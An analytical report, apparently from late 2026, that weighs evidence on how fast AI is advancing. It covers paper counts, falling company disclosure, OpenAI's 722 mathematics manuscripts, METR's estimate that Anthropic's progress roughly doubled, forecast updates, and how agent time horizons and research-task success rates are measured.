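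| Count | Period | At the start | At the end | Average growth a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI publications in computer science (Stanford HAI) | 2013–2024 | 102,000 | 258,000 | 9% |
| Submissions to NeurIPS | 2020–2025 | 9,467 | 21,575 | 18% |
| Papers in three arXiv categories (MoClaw) | 2018–2025 | 17,635 | 114,888 | 31% |

The arXiv figure is the least certain. Authors can list a paper in several categories, so adding up three categories may count some papers twice. The general AI category grew thirteenfold in seven years, while the language and machine learning categories together grew about fivefold, so some of the growth could come from authors attaching the AI label to more kinds of work. MoClaw also gives a doubling time of 2.3 years, using a shortcut that works only for slow growth. At 31% a year, the count doubles every 2.6 years.

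The rise seems to have continued into 2026. MoClaw's latest twelve-month total is 147,565 papers, 28% more than in 2025. That equals about 5% of all the papers in all fields that arXiv had received since 1991, according to arXiv's *Monthly Submissions* (2026).

But Stanford HAI's count of publications did not reflect the clearest recent change in the pace of AI, the acceleration in capability around 2024. Publications grew by only 6.3% that year, less than their long-run average growth. One reason is that a count of papers mostly measures activity in universities, which produced 68% of the 2024 AI papers with a known affiliation, while companies produced 11%. Companies built 87 of the 95 notable AI models of 2025, and universities built one.

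University and nonprofit research can still affect the frontier. OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, matches xAI's Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters. Stanford HAI credits this to careful selection of training data, and any company can use a published method. Counts of papers give every paper the same weight, even though one paper like this may matter more than ten thousand others.

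The Stanford figures also lag. The 2026 edition ends with 2024, so the count will not cover the second half of 2026 for some time.

### More papers or more results

The number of published papers depends on three things:

papers = R × k × s,

where *R* is the number of research results, *k* is the number of papers written per result, and *s* is the share of those papers that their authors publish. Only *R* has much to do with the pace of research.

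Suppose the number of papers rises by 31% in a year. If *k* also rises by 31% and *s* stays the same, researchers found no more results than the year before. If *k* rises by only 10% and *s* falls by a fifth, the number of results rose by 49%.

There are good reasons to think *k* is rising. Universities judge researchers partly by how much they publish, which rewards splitting one result into several papers, and AI tools make each paper quicker to write. Demirer and colleagues found that AI tools increased programmers' commits far more than their releases, and the tools could easily increase research drafts far more than findings.

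It is harder to show that AI caused any particular jump in submissions. Peter Woit, who writes the blog Not Even Wrong, noticed that arXiv's section for theoretical high-energy physics had 780 submissions in December 2024 and 1,192 in December 2025. He speculated that AI had generated some of them. *AI analysis on AI impact on hep-th publications* (Chang, 2026) confirmed the figures with an AI coding agent, but noted that the search used the date of each paper's most recent version.

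That setting can show growth even when the number of new papers hasn't risen. If an author posts a paper in December 2024 and revises it in March 2025, the paper moves from December's total to March's. Older months keep losing papers this way, while the newest month has lost few and gains older papers that authors have just revised. A fair comparison needs the date of first submission, so Chang reran the searches using that date.

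Rule changes can also lower a paper count. In 2025 arXiv restricted review articles and position papers in computer science, which lowers the number of papers without lowering the number of new results. Conferences that limit how many papers one author can submit have the same effect. Before comparing earlier years with later ones, analysts would need to remove the earlier papers that the new rules would have excluded.

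Paper counts are decent evidence that more people are working on AI and writing about it, but very weak evidence about whether the best models are improving faster or slower.

### What companies no longer disclose

For the companies at the frontier, the main uncertainty is *s*. They don't say how much of their research they keep private, but they are disclosing less and less about their models. In 2020, about as many notable models came with open-source training code as without any. In 2025, according to Stanford HAI, developers withheld the training code for 80 of 95 notable models and made it open source for four.

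Missing disclosures can make it look as if model growth has slowed. The largest reported parameter counts have stayed near 1 trillion for three years, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have not disclosed the sizes of several of their most resource-intensive models, which are the ones most likely to show continued growth. Training compute, which outsiders can sometimes estimate, kept rising through 2025, though such estimates are lacking for the leading closed models of 2026.

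*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025), the most systematic study of disclosure, scored 13 developers of general-purpose AI models on 100 questions, such as whether a company discloses how much compute it used in the final training run. The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 41 in 2025.

The last fall was steep partly because the method changed. The researchers rewrote the questions for 2025, and Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) acknowledges that they made several harder to satisfy. They also added Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI, which all scored poorly. Judging by the published group averages, the other nine companies averaged about 49, so the four additions lowered the overall average by about eight points.

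Changes at individual companies are more informative:

| Company | Change in score, 2024 to 2025 |
|---|---|
| Amazon | −2 |
| Anthropic | −5 |
| Google | −6 |
| OpenAI | −14 |
| Meta | −29 |
| Mistral | −37 |

New questions alone could explain the small declines at Amazon, Anthropic and Google. They are a less convincing explanation for Meta's fall from 60 to 31 (Stanford University, 2025). Mistral's fall from 55 to 18 is harder to judge because each company prepared its own report in 2024, but in 2025 the researchers had to gather the information themselves for Mistral and five other companies. Companies that prepared their own reports scored considerably higher.

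Some disclosures disappeared outright, which a new way of scoring cannot explain. In 2024 AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, reported using 6 × 10^23 calculations to train its flagship model and gave figures for energy and carbon emissions. In 2025 it reported none of these.

The companies were most secretive about their training data, their training compute, and how customers use their models. None of the 13 adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests used to evaluate its model. A model that has seen the test questions can score higher without being more capable, so if the overlap grew from one model to the next, the benchmarks would overstate the pace of progress.

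A company may publish less because it has found less, or because its findings are too valuable to share with rivals, and outsiders can't easily tell which. Anthropic's redactions in METR's report leave readers with the same problem. Secrecy could also slow the field somewhat, since competitors have to rediscover methods they would once have read about.

### OpenAI's 722 mathematics manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* attributed the results to an unreleased internal model that also produced the company's September solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow.

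Two months earlier, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented ten results. The increase from ten to 722 is not a reliable measure of acceleration, because the two numbers count different things. The August results were a selection, limited to problems on which OpenAI said the main result had seen no progress for at least a decade. The October release was much broader. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* explains that the manuscripts belong to 372 families of related results, an average of about 1.9 manuscripts per family, and that a family can include consequences or alternative proofs of its main result.

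The model had worked on roughly 4,000 problems, so the number of published families equals about 9% of the problems posed. The actual success rate may differ, because OpenAI chose which results were significant enough to publish. The average result took the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking time. If the unsuccessful attempts took as long, the total was about 12,000 hours, or 32 hours per published family, which would still be very little for an original result in mathematics.

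Nobody outside OpenAI had reviewed most of the manuscripts. A day after the release, the company withdrew three of them because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript, and the other two depended on it. OpenAI also revised 14 others, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026).

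Those 17 are 2.4% of the total. The final share could be much higher, since experts had little time to read the rest. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expected most of the results to be correct or fixable, but thought some proofs would contain errors, possibly serious ones. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that OpenAI called the manuscripts raw research data rather than polished papers.

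### What a computer check can confirm

OpenAI supplied Lean versions of about 42% of the main results. Lean is a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. A proof checked this way is much stronger evidence than a manuscript that no expert has read. But Lean checks only the statement written in its code, so a person still has to confirm that it matches the paper's claim.

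A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that OpenAI's Lean proof for the Navier–Stokes problem did not match the argument in its paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thought the Lean code probably did solve the problem. OpenAI said its models might have produced two different proofs.

On 26 October OpenAI announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, the mathematical framework behind much of particle physics, exists. It gave the 1,147-page text to a committee of five physicists, who later released the Lean code with a validation and an assessment, but not the text. The blog post *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* argued that OpenAI had proved a weak form of existence, which the official description of the prize problem excludes unless the proof also establishes further properties. If this is right, the announcement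 could be misleading even if the proof is valid.

Lean also cannot check whether a result is new. Experts who read the August results found that two of the most exciting ones used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them, Scientific American reported. This contradicted OpenAI's claim about a decade without progress. Several mathematicians doubted that anyone at OpenAI would have thought of the questions behind some of the October results, and suggested that the model had posed them itself. OpenAI did not answer Scientific American's question about this. If a model chooses problems it can solve, its number of successes is weaker evidence of how it would do on problems that people already cared about.

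### A capability without a method

The advisory group that OpenAI consulted had asked AI companies to disclose the model, prompts and compute behind their mathematical results, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*. OpenAI gave an average for compute and published summaries of the model's reasoning for ten of the 372 families. But it did not publish its prompts or the compute used on each problem, as Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* notes. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* adds that OpenAI did not name the model.

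OpenAI said that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent. Sutherland advised treating such claims as unverified until people could use the model and reproduce the results. Without more detail, outsiders also can't tell how much of the improvement came from larger pretraining, more reinforcement learning or longer thinking. If Ord is right that the easy gains from reinforcement learning may be nearly exhausted, the source of the improvement matters a great deal for the pace of future progress.

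The release is still good evidence of what the model can do. Even if half the families turned out to be wrong, trivial or already known, 186 would remain. OpenAI also said in September that a model had solved more than 100 long-standing open problems in less than a month of training. So by autumn, despite its August pause, the company almost certainly had a model much better at mathematics than any it was selling. The evidence doesn't show how quickly OpenAI reached that level.

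Measuring that would require giving successive models the same problems and the same amount of compute, and reporting failures as well as successes. Sutherland has asked OpenAI to publish the problems its model could not solve, and the company says there are thousands of them. These would be the most useful for such a test, because later models may learn the solutions to the others from the manuscripts OpenAI has already put online.

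## METR's inspection of Anthropic in autumn 2026

METR was able to compare successive unreleased models at Anthropic, though on benchmarks rather than unsolved mathematical problems. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, its staff studied the company's internal records to learn whether AI was speeding up AI research. On 5 November, METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR called this estimate very uncertain and would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. Brinsa notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) that the team was not unanimous.

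### What METR saw

Four METR researchers worked on the study, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). Their combined time equalled that of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and received data on training compute, the efficiency of training methods, staff numbers, the use of AI agents and the scores of unreleased models. They did not ask to try the unreleased models, and Anthropic did not offer access.

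Anthropic turned down a few requests for data and, midway through the inspection, dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. The check might have helped to explain the result, because moving computing power from safety to capabilities could speed up progress without any help from AI.

### Dividing one slope by another

METR's main public evidence comes from AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. It covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal ones, according to hugobowne, in *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. Anthropic joins these to Epoch AI's public data, but few results link the two sets, so its scores aren't directly comparable with public ones. METR's method needs only the growth within one index. It fits a line to the scores before October 2025 and another to the scores after it, then divides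 the slopes:

acceleration = slope after October 2025 / slope before October 2025.

If scores had risen by 12 points a year before the break and by 24 after it, the acceleration would be 2. METR estimated an acceleration of 1.9, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. At 1.9, Anthropic made almost as much progress in one year as it would have made in two at its old pace. The interval understates the real uncertainty because it accounts only for errors in each model's score, not for doubts about which models to include or how to construct the index.

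### What the unreleased models add

According to Infobae, the lower estimate of 1.7 came from the system card (a technical document that accompanies a release) for Anthropic's Haiku 5.5 model and left out the newest internal models.

A single unreleased model can make this much difference. Suppose, as an invented example, that the index stood at 100 in October 2025 after rising 1 point a month.

| Months after October 2025 | Model | Score |
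|---|---|---|
| 3 | released | 104 |
| 6 | released | 111 |
| 9 | released | 115 |
| 12 | unreleased | 125 |

If the new line has to start at 100, the slope that best fits the three released models is

(3 × 4 + 6 × 11 + 9 × 15) / (3² + 6² + 9²) = 213/126 ≈ 1.7 points a month.

With the unreleased model it becomes

(213 + 12 × 25) / (126 + 12²) = 513/270 = 1.9 points a month.

The old pace was 1 point a month, so these slopes are also the accelerations. The newest model affects the estimate most because it lies furthest from the start of the line, but adding it can also lower the estimate. If progress had returned to the old pace after the ninth month, the unreleased model would have scored 118, and the acceleration would have fallen to 1.6.

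METR dated each model by the day most Anthropic employees gained access to it, because unreleased models have no launch date. Using launch dates for released models and internal dates for the others would have made the newest models appear too early relative to the rest, exaggerating the speed-up.

### A lasting change or a single jump

If the speed-up was a single step at Mythos, it was a large one. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* estimated that the step from Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview delivered more than eight months of progress in two months. With those extra six months or so, an otherwise ordinary year would contain about 18 months of progress, or 1.5 times the usual pace. This step alone could therefore account for more than half of the speed-up METR measured.

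If there were only a single jump, two years would contain 30 months' worth of progress, and the acceleration would fall to 1.25. A lasting change would keep the acceleration near its present level. Brinsa reports that the newest unreleased models made a lasting change look more plausible. This evidence is useful but covers only a few months, because Anthropic finished training those models between July and October.

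The result also depends on when the later period begins. If it began in February 2026, just before the Mythos jump, it would contain 14 months' worth of progress in eight months. The same jump would give an acceleration of 1.75 instead of 1.5.

Epoch AI found that progress in public models accelerated in 2024, only a month after the start of METR's earlier period. METR's estimate therefore mostly compares the past year with progress that was already fast by the standards of 2022 and 2023, so it doesn't simply count the arrival of reasoning models a second time.

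### Why the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9

Other analyses of the same benchmarks give accelerations from 1.1 to 2.9, as Lorica (2026) also notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. The largest differences come from assumptions about how difficulty is distributed across the tasks. Most of these alternatives fit the data about equally well.

This assumption matters because Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated. On the S-shaped curve that Epoch AI uses, raising a benchmark score from 95% to 98% requires about eight times the capability gain of raising it from 50% to 53%. That is reasonable if the last few tasks are much harder than the rest, but the gain from 95% to 98% represents a much smaller advance if they are only slightly harder. The assumption affects the recent slope most because the newest models score closest to full marks.

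The benchmark scores alone therefore can't rule out an acceleration of only 1.1. METR's judgment that the true figure is about 2 also relies on interviews, surveys and internal measures of research progress, many of which the public cannot see.

### Anthropic and the rest of the industry

When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR said this could be because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models' capabilities, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

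The lower figure also fits METR's warning that Anthropic's growth before late 2025 may have been unusually slow. Suppose the industry's best score rises by a steady 15 points a year. A company that starts at the same score but gains only 10 points a year will be 7.5 points behind after 18 months. To catch up over the next year, it must gain 22.5 points, more than double its earlier pace, even though the industry's pace has not changed.

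Some of Anthropic's acceleration may have come from catching up with its competitors. Anthropic trailed the industry's best score on Epoch AI's public index from September 2024 to June 2026, and that best score has lately risen only slightly faster than its trend. Anthropic's acceleration should therefore not be taken as the acceleration of AI as a whole. But catching up can't easily explain continued fast progress once a company has reached the front, so Anthropic's unreleased models are evidence that catching up isn't the full explanation.

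### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Anthropic could still have been using more compute each year. If each doubling of compute adds about the same number of index points, compute growing at a constant percentage rate adds about the same number every year, so it contributes to progress without accelerating it.

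Suppose an index was rising by 12 points a year, with 6 points coming from more compute and 6 from better methods and data. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, the index can rise by 24 points a year only if the contribution from methods and data triples to 18. METR had therefore expected any large acceleration to be surprising, according to the German translation of its text in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*. The conclusion about compute rests on Anthropic's own records, which outsiders can't check.

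METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, according to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*. METR called this figure uncertain and thought other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share. One researcher said people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to program, but now tried far more. Another said hiring was probably the biggest cause of the speed-up.

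In informal Slack polls, employees estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. The Indian Express reports that this was double their estimate for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR gave these answers very little weight. Even if they were accurate, the company's research would speed up much less, because employees still have to wait for training runs and decide what to try next.

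If AI makes a share *s* of the work 12 times faster and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole process speeds up by

1 / (1 − s + s/12).

For the overall pace to double, *s* must be about 55%. At that share, an increase in individual productivity from 6 times to 12 times would raise the overall pace only from about 1.8 times to 2 times. Staff could therefore report large gains while the company's rate of progress barely changed.

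For now, AI mostly assists Anthropic's researchers. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, though researchers described "signs of life". If AI did more work independently, *s* would rise, and so would the limit on how much faster research could go.

### No strong bottleneck for twelve months

METR looked for bottlenecks in algorithmic progress, data, training compute and compute for experiments. It saw no convincing evidence that any of these would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. It was not confident in this conclusion, because its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more detailed information.

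This is evidence against Ord's forecast of appreciable slowing from 2027. METR had access to internal data on the efficiency of reinforcement learning, whereas Ord had to estimate it from a few published charts. But Anthropic redacted the details of METR's bottleneck analysis, so Ord cannot compare METR's numbers with his own. METR's forecast also ends in autumn 2027, before the pause in Texas data-centre approvals is likely to have much effect on available computing power.

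METR considered technical and supply limits, but a company can also choose to slow down. METR's estimate compares a whole year with the period before it, so it cannot isolate the effect of Amodei's appeal in September or of Anthropic's decisions to hold back a model and postpone a training run.

### What Anthropic redacted

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the key evidence, including forecasts and estimates of algorithmic progress. METR could still disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on that material.

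Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy for increasingly capable models, defended the redactions in a statement carried by ETV Bharat. He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster, which would increase the risks that worried METR. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions and wrote that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, "but it's hard to say exactly how much". He also promised a report in the coming weeks with Anthropic's own analysis of its progress and where it stood under its safety policy.

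McCandlish's reason is plausible, since a rival could use a detailed account of which methods had worked. It is less persuasive for evidence that would reveal little about methods, such as how leaving out one model at a time changes the estimate. A sceptic quoted by Mother Jones said that the report "is missing too much", and METR's Cotra called for far more and better evidence. thezvi supported the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic.

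Publishing all the evidence might not have settled the matter, but it would have let readers see where the disagreements were. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were unsure how to combine it.

Critics also doubt METR's independence because it depends on companies for access. METR noted that criticising the redactions could affect its future access. It took no payment from Anthropic but received free use of the company's models for the work. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

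METR has nevertheless contradicted Anthropic in public. In May, METR (2026) concluded that an earlier Anthropic report on the risks of automated research did not adequately support its conclusion. According to Brinsa, Anthropic wrote in its public risk report in August that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. In a private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate of just under a twofold speed-up and described a larger one as plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 times from one indicator in that version.

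In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. This disagreement makes it less likely that METR merely repeated what Anthropic wanted to hear, though Anthropic's choices about what to provide and redact could still have biased the review more subtly. Anthropic's interests were also mixed, because faster progress could attract investors before its stock-market listing but also strengthen the case for regulation.

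### Tasks with answers that are easy to check

METR's estimate applies to tasks with clear instructions and gradable results. Reinforcement learning works best on such tasks, so models may be improving at them much faster than at choosing a research direction or judging whether a result matters. METR tested models later in November and found them weaker at judgment than at coding, Newsroom America reported.

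This matters more for METR's estimate than for most benchmark results, because the fear of runaway progress depends on AI taking over research. If judgment remains a human task, faster coding will speed up research less and less. However, METR also saw signs that AECI had sometimes understated the growth of AI's real-world impact, so its focus on checkable tasks does not always exaggerate progress.

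The company data that Naam uses also show slower growth on real research tasks than benchmarks suggest, but they come mainly from OpenAI and Google because Anthropic had not released comparable data. These data are a good reason not to apply METR's estimate to all work, but they do not show whether the estimate is right for Anthropic.

### How the AI Futures Project changed its forecasts

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, substantially changed its forecasts within a week of METR's report. The group wrote *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI systems automate AI research and progress then becomes extremely fast. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) had already moved Kokotajlo's median date for an AI that could replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*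 (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported that the group had more evidence but had shortened its timelines only slightly.

The November forecast, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), concerns a more demanding milestone, the *superhuman AI researcher*. A company reaches it when it would rather rely on AI alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had previously put the chance of this happening before 2029 at 50%. In the update, all the forecasters expected it to happen in 2027 unless someone deliberately and substantially slowed development.

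They reached this view by separating AI's contribution from METR's overall estimate. If the pace of progress has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the change on a logarithmic scale, AI multiplies the pace by 2^0.8, or about 1.7. They calculated that this was five months ahead of *AI 2027*. They published quickly and warned that their modelling might contain errors, though they thought these were very unlikely to undermine the main conclusions.

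Their forecast depends on both METR figures, which are uncertain. If the overall acceleration were 1.3, AI's contribution would be only about 1.2 by the same calculation. That is within the 1.15 to 1.3 range that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected for 2026, so it would give little reason to change a forecast. If the overall acceleration were 3, AI's contribution would be about 2.4, and even the new forecast might be too cautious. METR considered overall accelerations of both 1.3 and 3 plausible.

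Others who accepted METR's main finding changed their views less. thezvi, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and worried that some people were treating superintelligence that year as the expected outcome rather than a possibility. He also argued that much of the change in opinion was overdue, because Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing similar speed-ups for months.

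## How much work AI agents finish in tests and in the laboratories

Forecasts of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 depend on AI agents taking over the daily work of AI research. On 18 November 2026, OpenAI reported on jobs that its own researchers had given to agents. The agents completed fewer than half of the jobs that would take a person two to four hours. Two days later, METR reported that, on a new set of test tasks, the best models could finish about a week of human work.

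### METR's new time horizons

Faisal (2026), citing The Information, reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can complete tasks that take a person about a working week. He adds that this task length, called the time horizon, is doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold each year.

METR's earlier estimates of the doubling time varied a lot. In its first paper on the measure, in March 2025, METR estimated about seven months. In January 2026, METR (2026) recalculated the horizons of 14 models with a larger set of tasks and found faster growth in recent years.

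| Published | Period covered | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 2019 to 2024 | about 7 months | 3.3 times |
| January 2026 | since 2023 | 131 days (4.3 months) | 7 times |
| January 2026 | since 2024 | 89 days (2.9 months) | 17 times |
| November 2026 | recent models | about 3.6 months | 10 times |

The last two rows could suggest that growth slowed during 2026. The difference between them is larger than the 10% by which ErnestScribbler's variants changed the doubling time, so uncertainty about human completion times probably doesn't explain it alone. But METR had also changed the tasks, and the 3.6-month doubling time falls between its two January estimates. METR later corrected a modelling error that had raised recent horizons, though this would lengthen the 89-day doubling time by only a few days.

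Comparing individual models gives a similar pace. On METR's January tasks, GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a 50% horizon of about three hours. If Astra's working week is also a 50% horizon, the horizon rose from about 3 hours to 40 in thirteen months, doubling about every three and a half months.

### Tasks too long to time

METR needed new tasks because few of the old ones were still too hard for models. It reported that the January set had 228 tasks, up from 170, and that 31 of them took people at least eight hours, up from 14. Even so, METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described the set as nearly saturated. Lee (2026) therefore concluded in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the apparent acceleration of early 2026 could be a statistical artefact.

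Longer tasks solve that problem, but timing skilled people on a week-long task is slow and expensive. Faisal reports that most of the human times in the new set are estimates. An error that affects only the longest tasks would change the doubling time, unlike one shared by all the tasks.

For example, a task that METR estimates at 40 hours might really take a skilled person 20. GPT-5's horizon would still be three hours, but Astra's would fall to 20, and the doubling time between them would lengthen from about 3.5 months to 4.7. If the task took 80 hours, the doubling time would shorten to 2.7 months. An error of this size in the long tasks could therefore hide a slowdown or create the appearance of one. Kinniment and colleagues describe these capabilities as "getting harder to measure" in the title of their paper.

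### Work that needs judgment

METR also tested a few kinds of work that can't be marked automatically. In one test, models designed evaluations for METR. Its staff would not have used any of them, but the designs had improved. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 reached what METR calls "borderline above the bar", while models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar", according to Newsroom America. In another test, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. There are too few such tasks to calculate a doubling time, and METR's Matt Putz expects trends in this kind of work to remain hard to establish.

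An earlier METR experiment suggests that how easy a task is for agents depends on more than whether it can be marked automatically. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes six models' attempts to improve the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a language model as quickly as possible. The result is a training time, which is easy to check, but competitors have to find ideas that earlier ones missed. METR estimated that people needed about 16 hours of work, worth roughly $2,500, for each 1% gain in speed.

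Each model could spend up to $10,000 per run. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 made no real progress, while GPT-5.5 gained about 1% and Opus 4.8 about 1.5%. METR summarised the results as an *expenditure horizon*, the budget below which an agent achieves a greater improvement than people would for the same money. The models' horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. Newer models had clearly improved, but hiring people was still better for large budgets. The cost of human work is very uncertain, since METR based it on interviews with two contributors and estimates by an AI model.

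### What OpenAI's agents finished

OpenAI's data come from work that its researchers actually wanted done. OpenAI gives these success rates for agents working on their own:

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success also depended heavily on the kind of work. The table below adds two figures from ixbt.com's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) to those in OpenAI's summary.

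| Kind of work | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments to train and test models | 29% |
| Writing code to run models and serve them to users | 25% |

Broader categories differed less. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) gives August to October figures of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

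Because of these differences, the average can rise even if the agents don't improve. If researchers gave agents only two kinds of task, monitoring and serving code, and monitoring made up a tenth of the tasks, the agents would succeed about 30% of the time. If monitoring made up half, the average would be 52%. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that changes in what researchers delegate may explain part of the rise.

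In its September report, OpenAI found that researchers were delegating longer and higher-level tasks than before. If the tasks had also become messier, the success rates would instead understate how much the agents had improved.

### Who decides whether an agent succeeded

OpenAI did the grading itself, mostly with AI. According to its September report, an AI agent classified the researchers' sessions by outcome. Task lengths were estimates of how long a person would have taken. OpenAI excluded sessions with uncertain outcomes and data points with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users.

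Leaving out uncertain cases can make the measured success rate too high or too low. If the classifier can't classify 20 tasks out of 100, and 46% of the other 80 succeed, the true success rate could be anywhere from 37% to 57%. TechRadar also reports that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that people have to correct. If the classifier misses these mistakes, it counts some failures as successes.

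OpenAI also counted human help differently in its September and November success rates. In September, it reported that more than half of successful tasks of four to eight hours had involved at least one human intervention. The November figures count only work that agents did on their own, and OpenAI had updated its method. Joining the two series in one chart would therefore show a misleading trend.

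OpenAI's researchers valued agents highly even though they often failed. An agent that fails half the time can still be useful if its failures do little harm and are easy to spot. In a survey of 101 staff, the median respondent would have given up 40% of their team's members to keep the best coding agents for three months. In a smaller poll, 27 of 28 researchers preferred the newest internal model to the help of a mid-career engineer with a model from 2024. These choices were hypothetical, but the researchers' actual use of agents also grew. Between May and October, agents' working time rose elevenfold, to 5.7 eight-hour days per researcher each day.

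### The same agent at different success rates

METR's results look much less impressive when the agent has to be reliable. tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, quotes METR's original results for GPT-5, which had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%. METR's formula can extend these to higher success rates:

| Required success rate | GPT-5's time horizon |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2 hours 17 minutes |
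| 80% | 25 minutes |
| 95% | about 4 minutes (calculated) |
| 99% | about 30 seconds (calculated) |

All four rows describe the same model on the same tasks. The figures in the last two are rough because the formula may not hold so far from the middle of the curve. The AI critic Gary Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that 50% is a low bar and that the chart doesn't address reliability. He also notes that METR's 80% curve has the same general shape as its 50% curve, at a much lower level. A stricter threshold therefore lowers the estimate of what agents can do, but it doesn't necessarily show slower progress.

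### Naam's comparison

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, the investor and author Ramez Naam argues that AI agents' real abilities are far below the benchmark trend and falling further behind it. He estimates that OpenAI's agents succeed on 80% of tasks that take about 16 minutes. He raised OpenAI's figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faults in the agents' tools. His estimate for Google's agents is nine minutes, based on a similar chart that Google published with Gemini 4 Argon. He calculates that the benchmark trend implies task lengths 33 times as long for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google.

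Naam uses 80% success on both sides, so his ratios are fairer than a comparison of Astra's working week with OpenAI's 16 minutes. The working week is 150 times as long, but part of that gap comes from the different success thresholds. If Astra's success rate fell with task length as GPT-5's did, its 80% horizon would be about 7 hours, which is about 27 times as long as OpenAI's.

His benchmark figures are estimates, not METR measurements. He starts from a model's ECI score and assumes that its 80% horizon doubles with every five points. This gives about 9 hours for OpenAI, close to the 7 hours above. A three-point error in the score would change the result by about half.

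The human times may also assume different levels of expertise. Naam notes that METR's times are for a generally skilled programmer, and that an expert in the field might be up to ten times faster. If OpenAI's estimates assume a researcher who already knows the company's systems, this could explain much of the gap. If such a researcher were ten times faster, a 33-fold gap would shrink to about threefold.

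The rest could come from the tasks themselves. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* lists ways that METR had acknowledged its original tasks differ from real work. A computer could mark every task, none involved working with other agents, and few penalised mistakes or required careful use of a scarce resource. These conditions make METR's tasks easier than most jobs. Researchers also ask for things that turn out to be impossible. Naam tried to correct for this, but only with an estimate.

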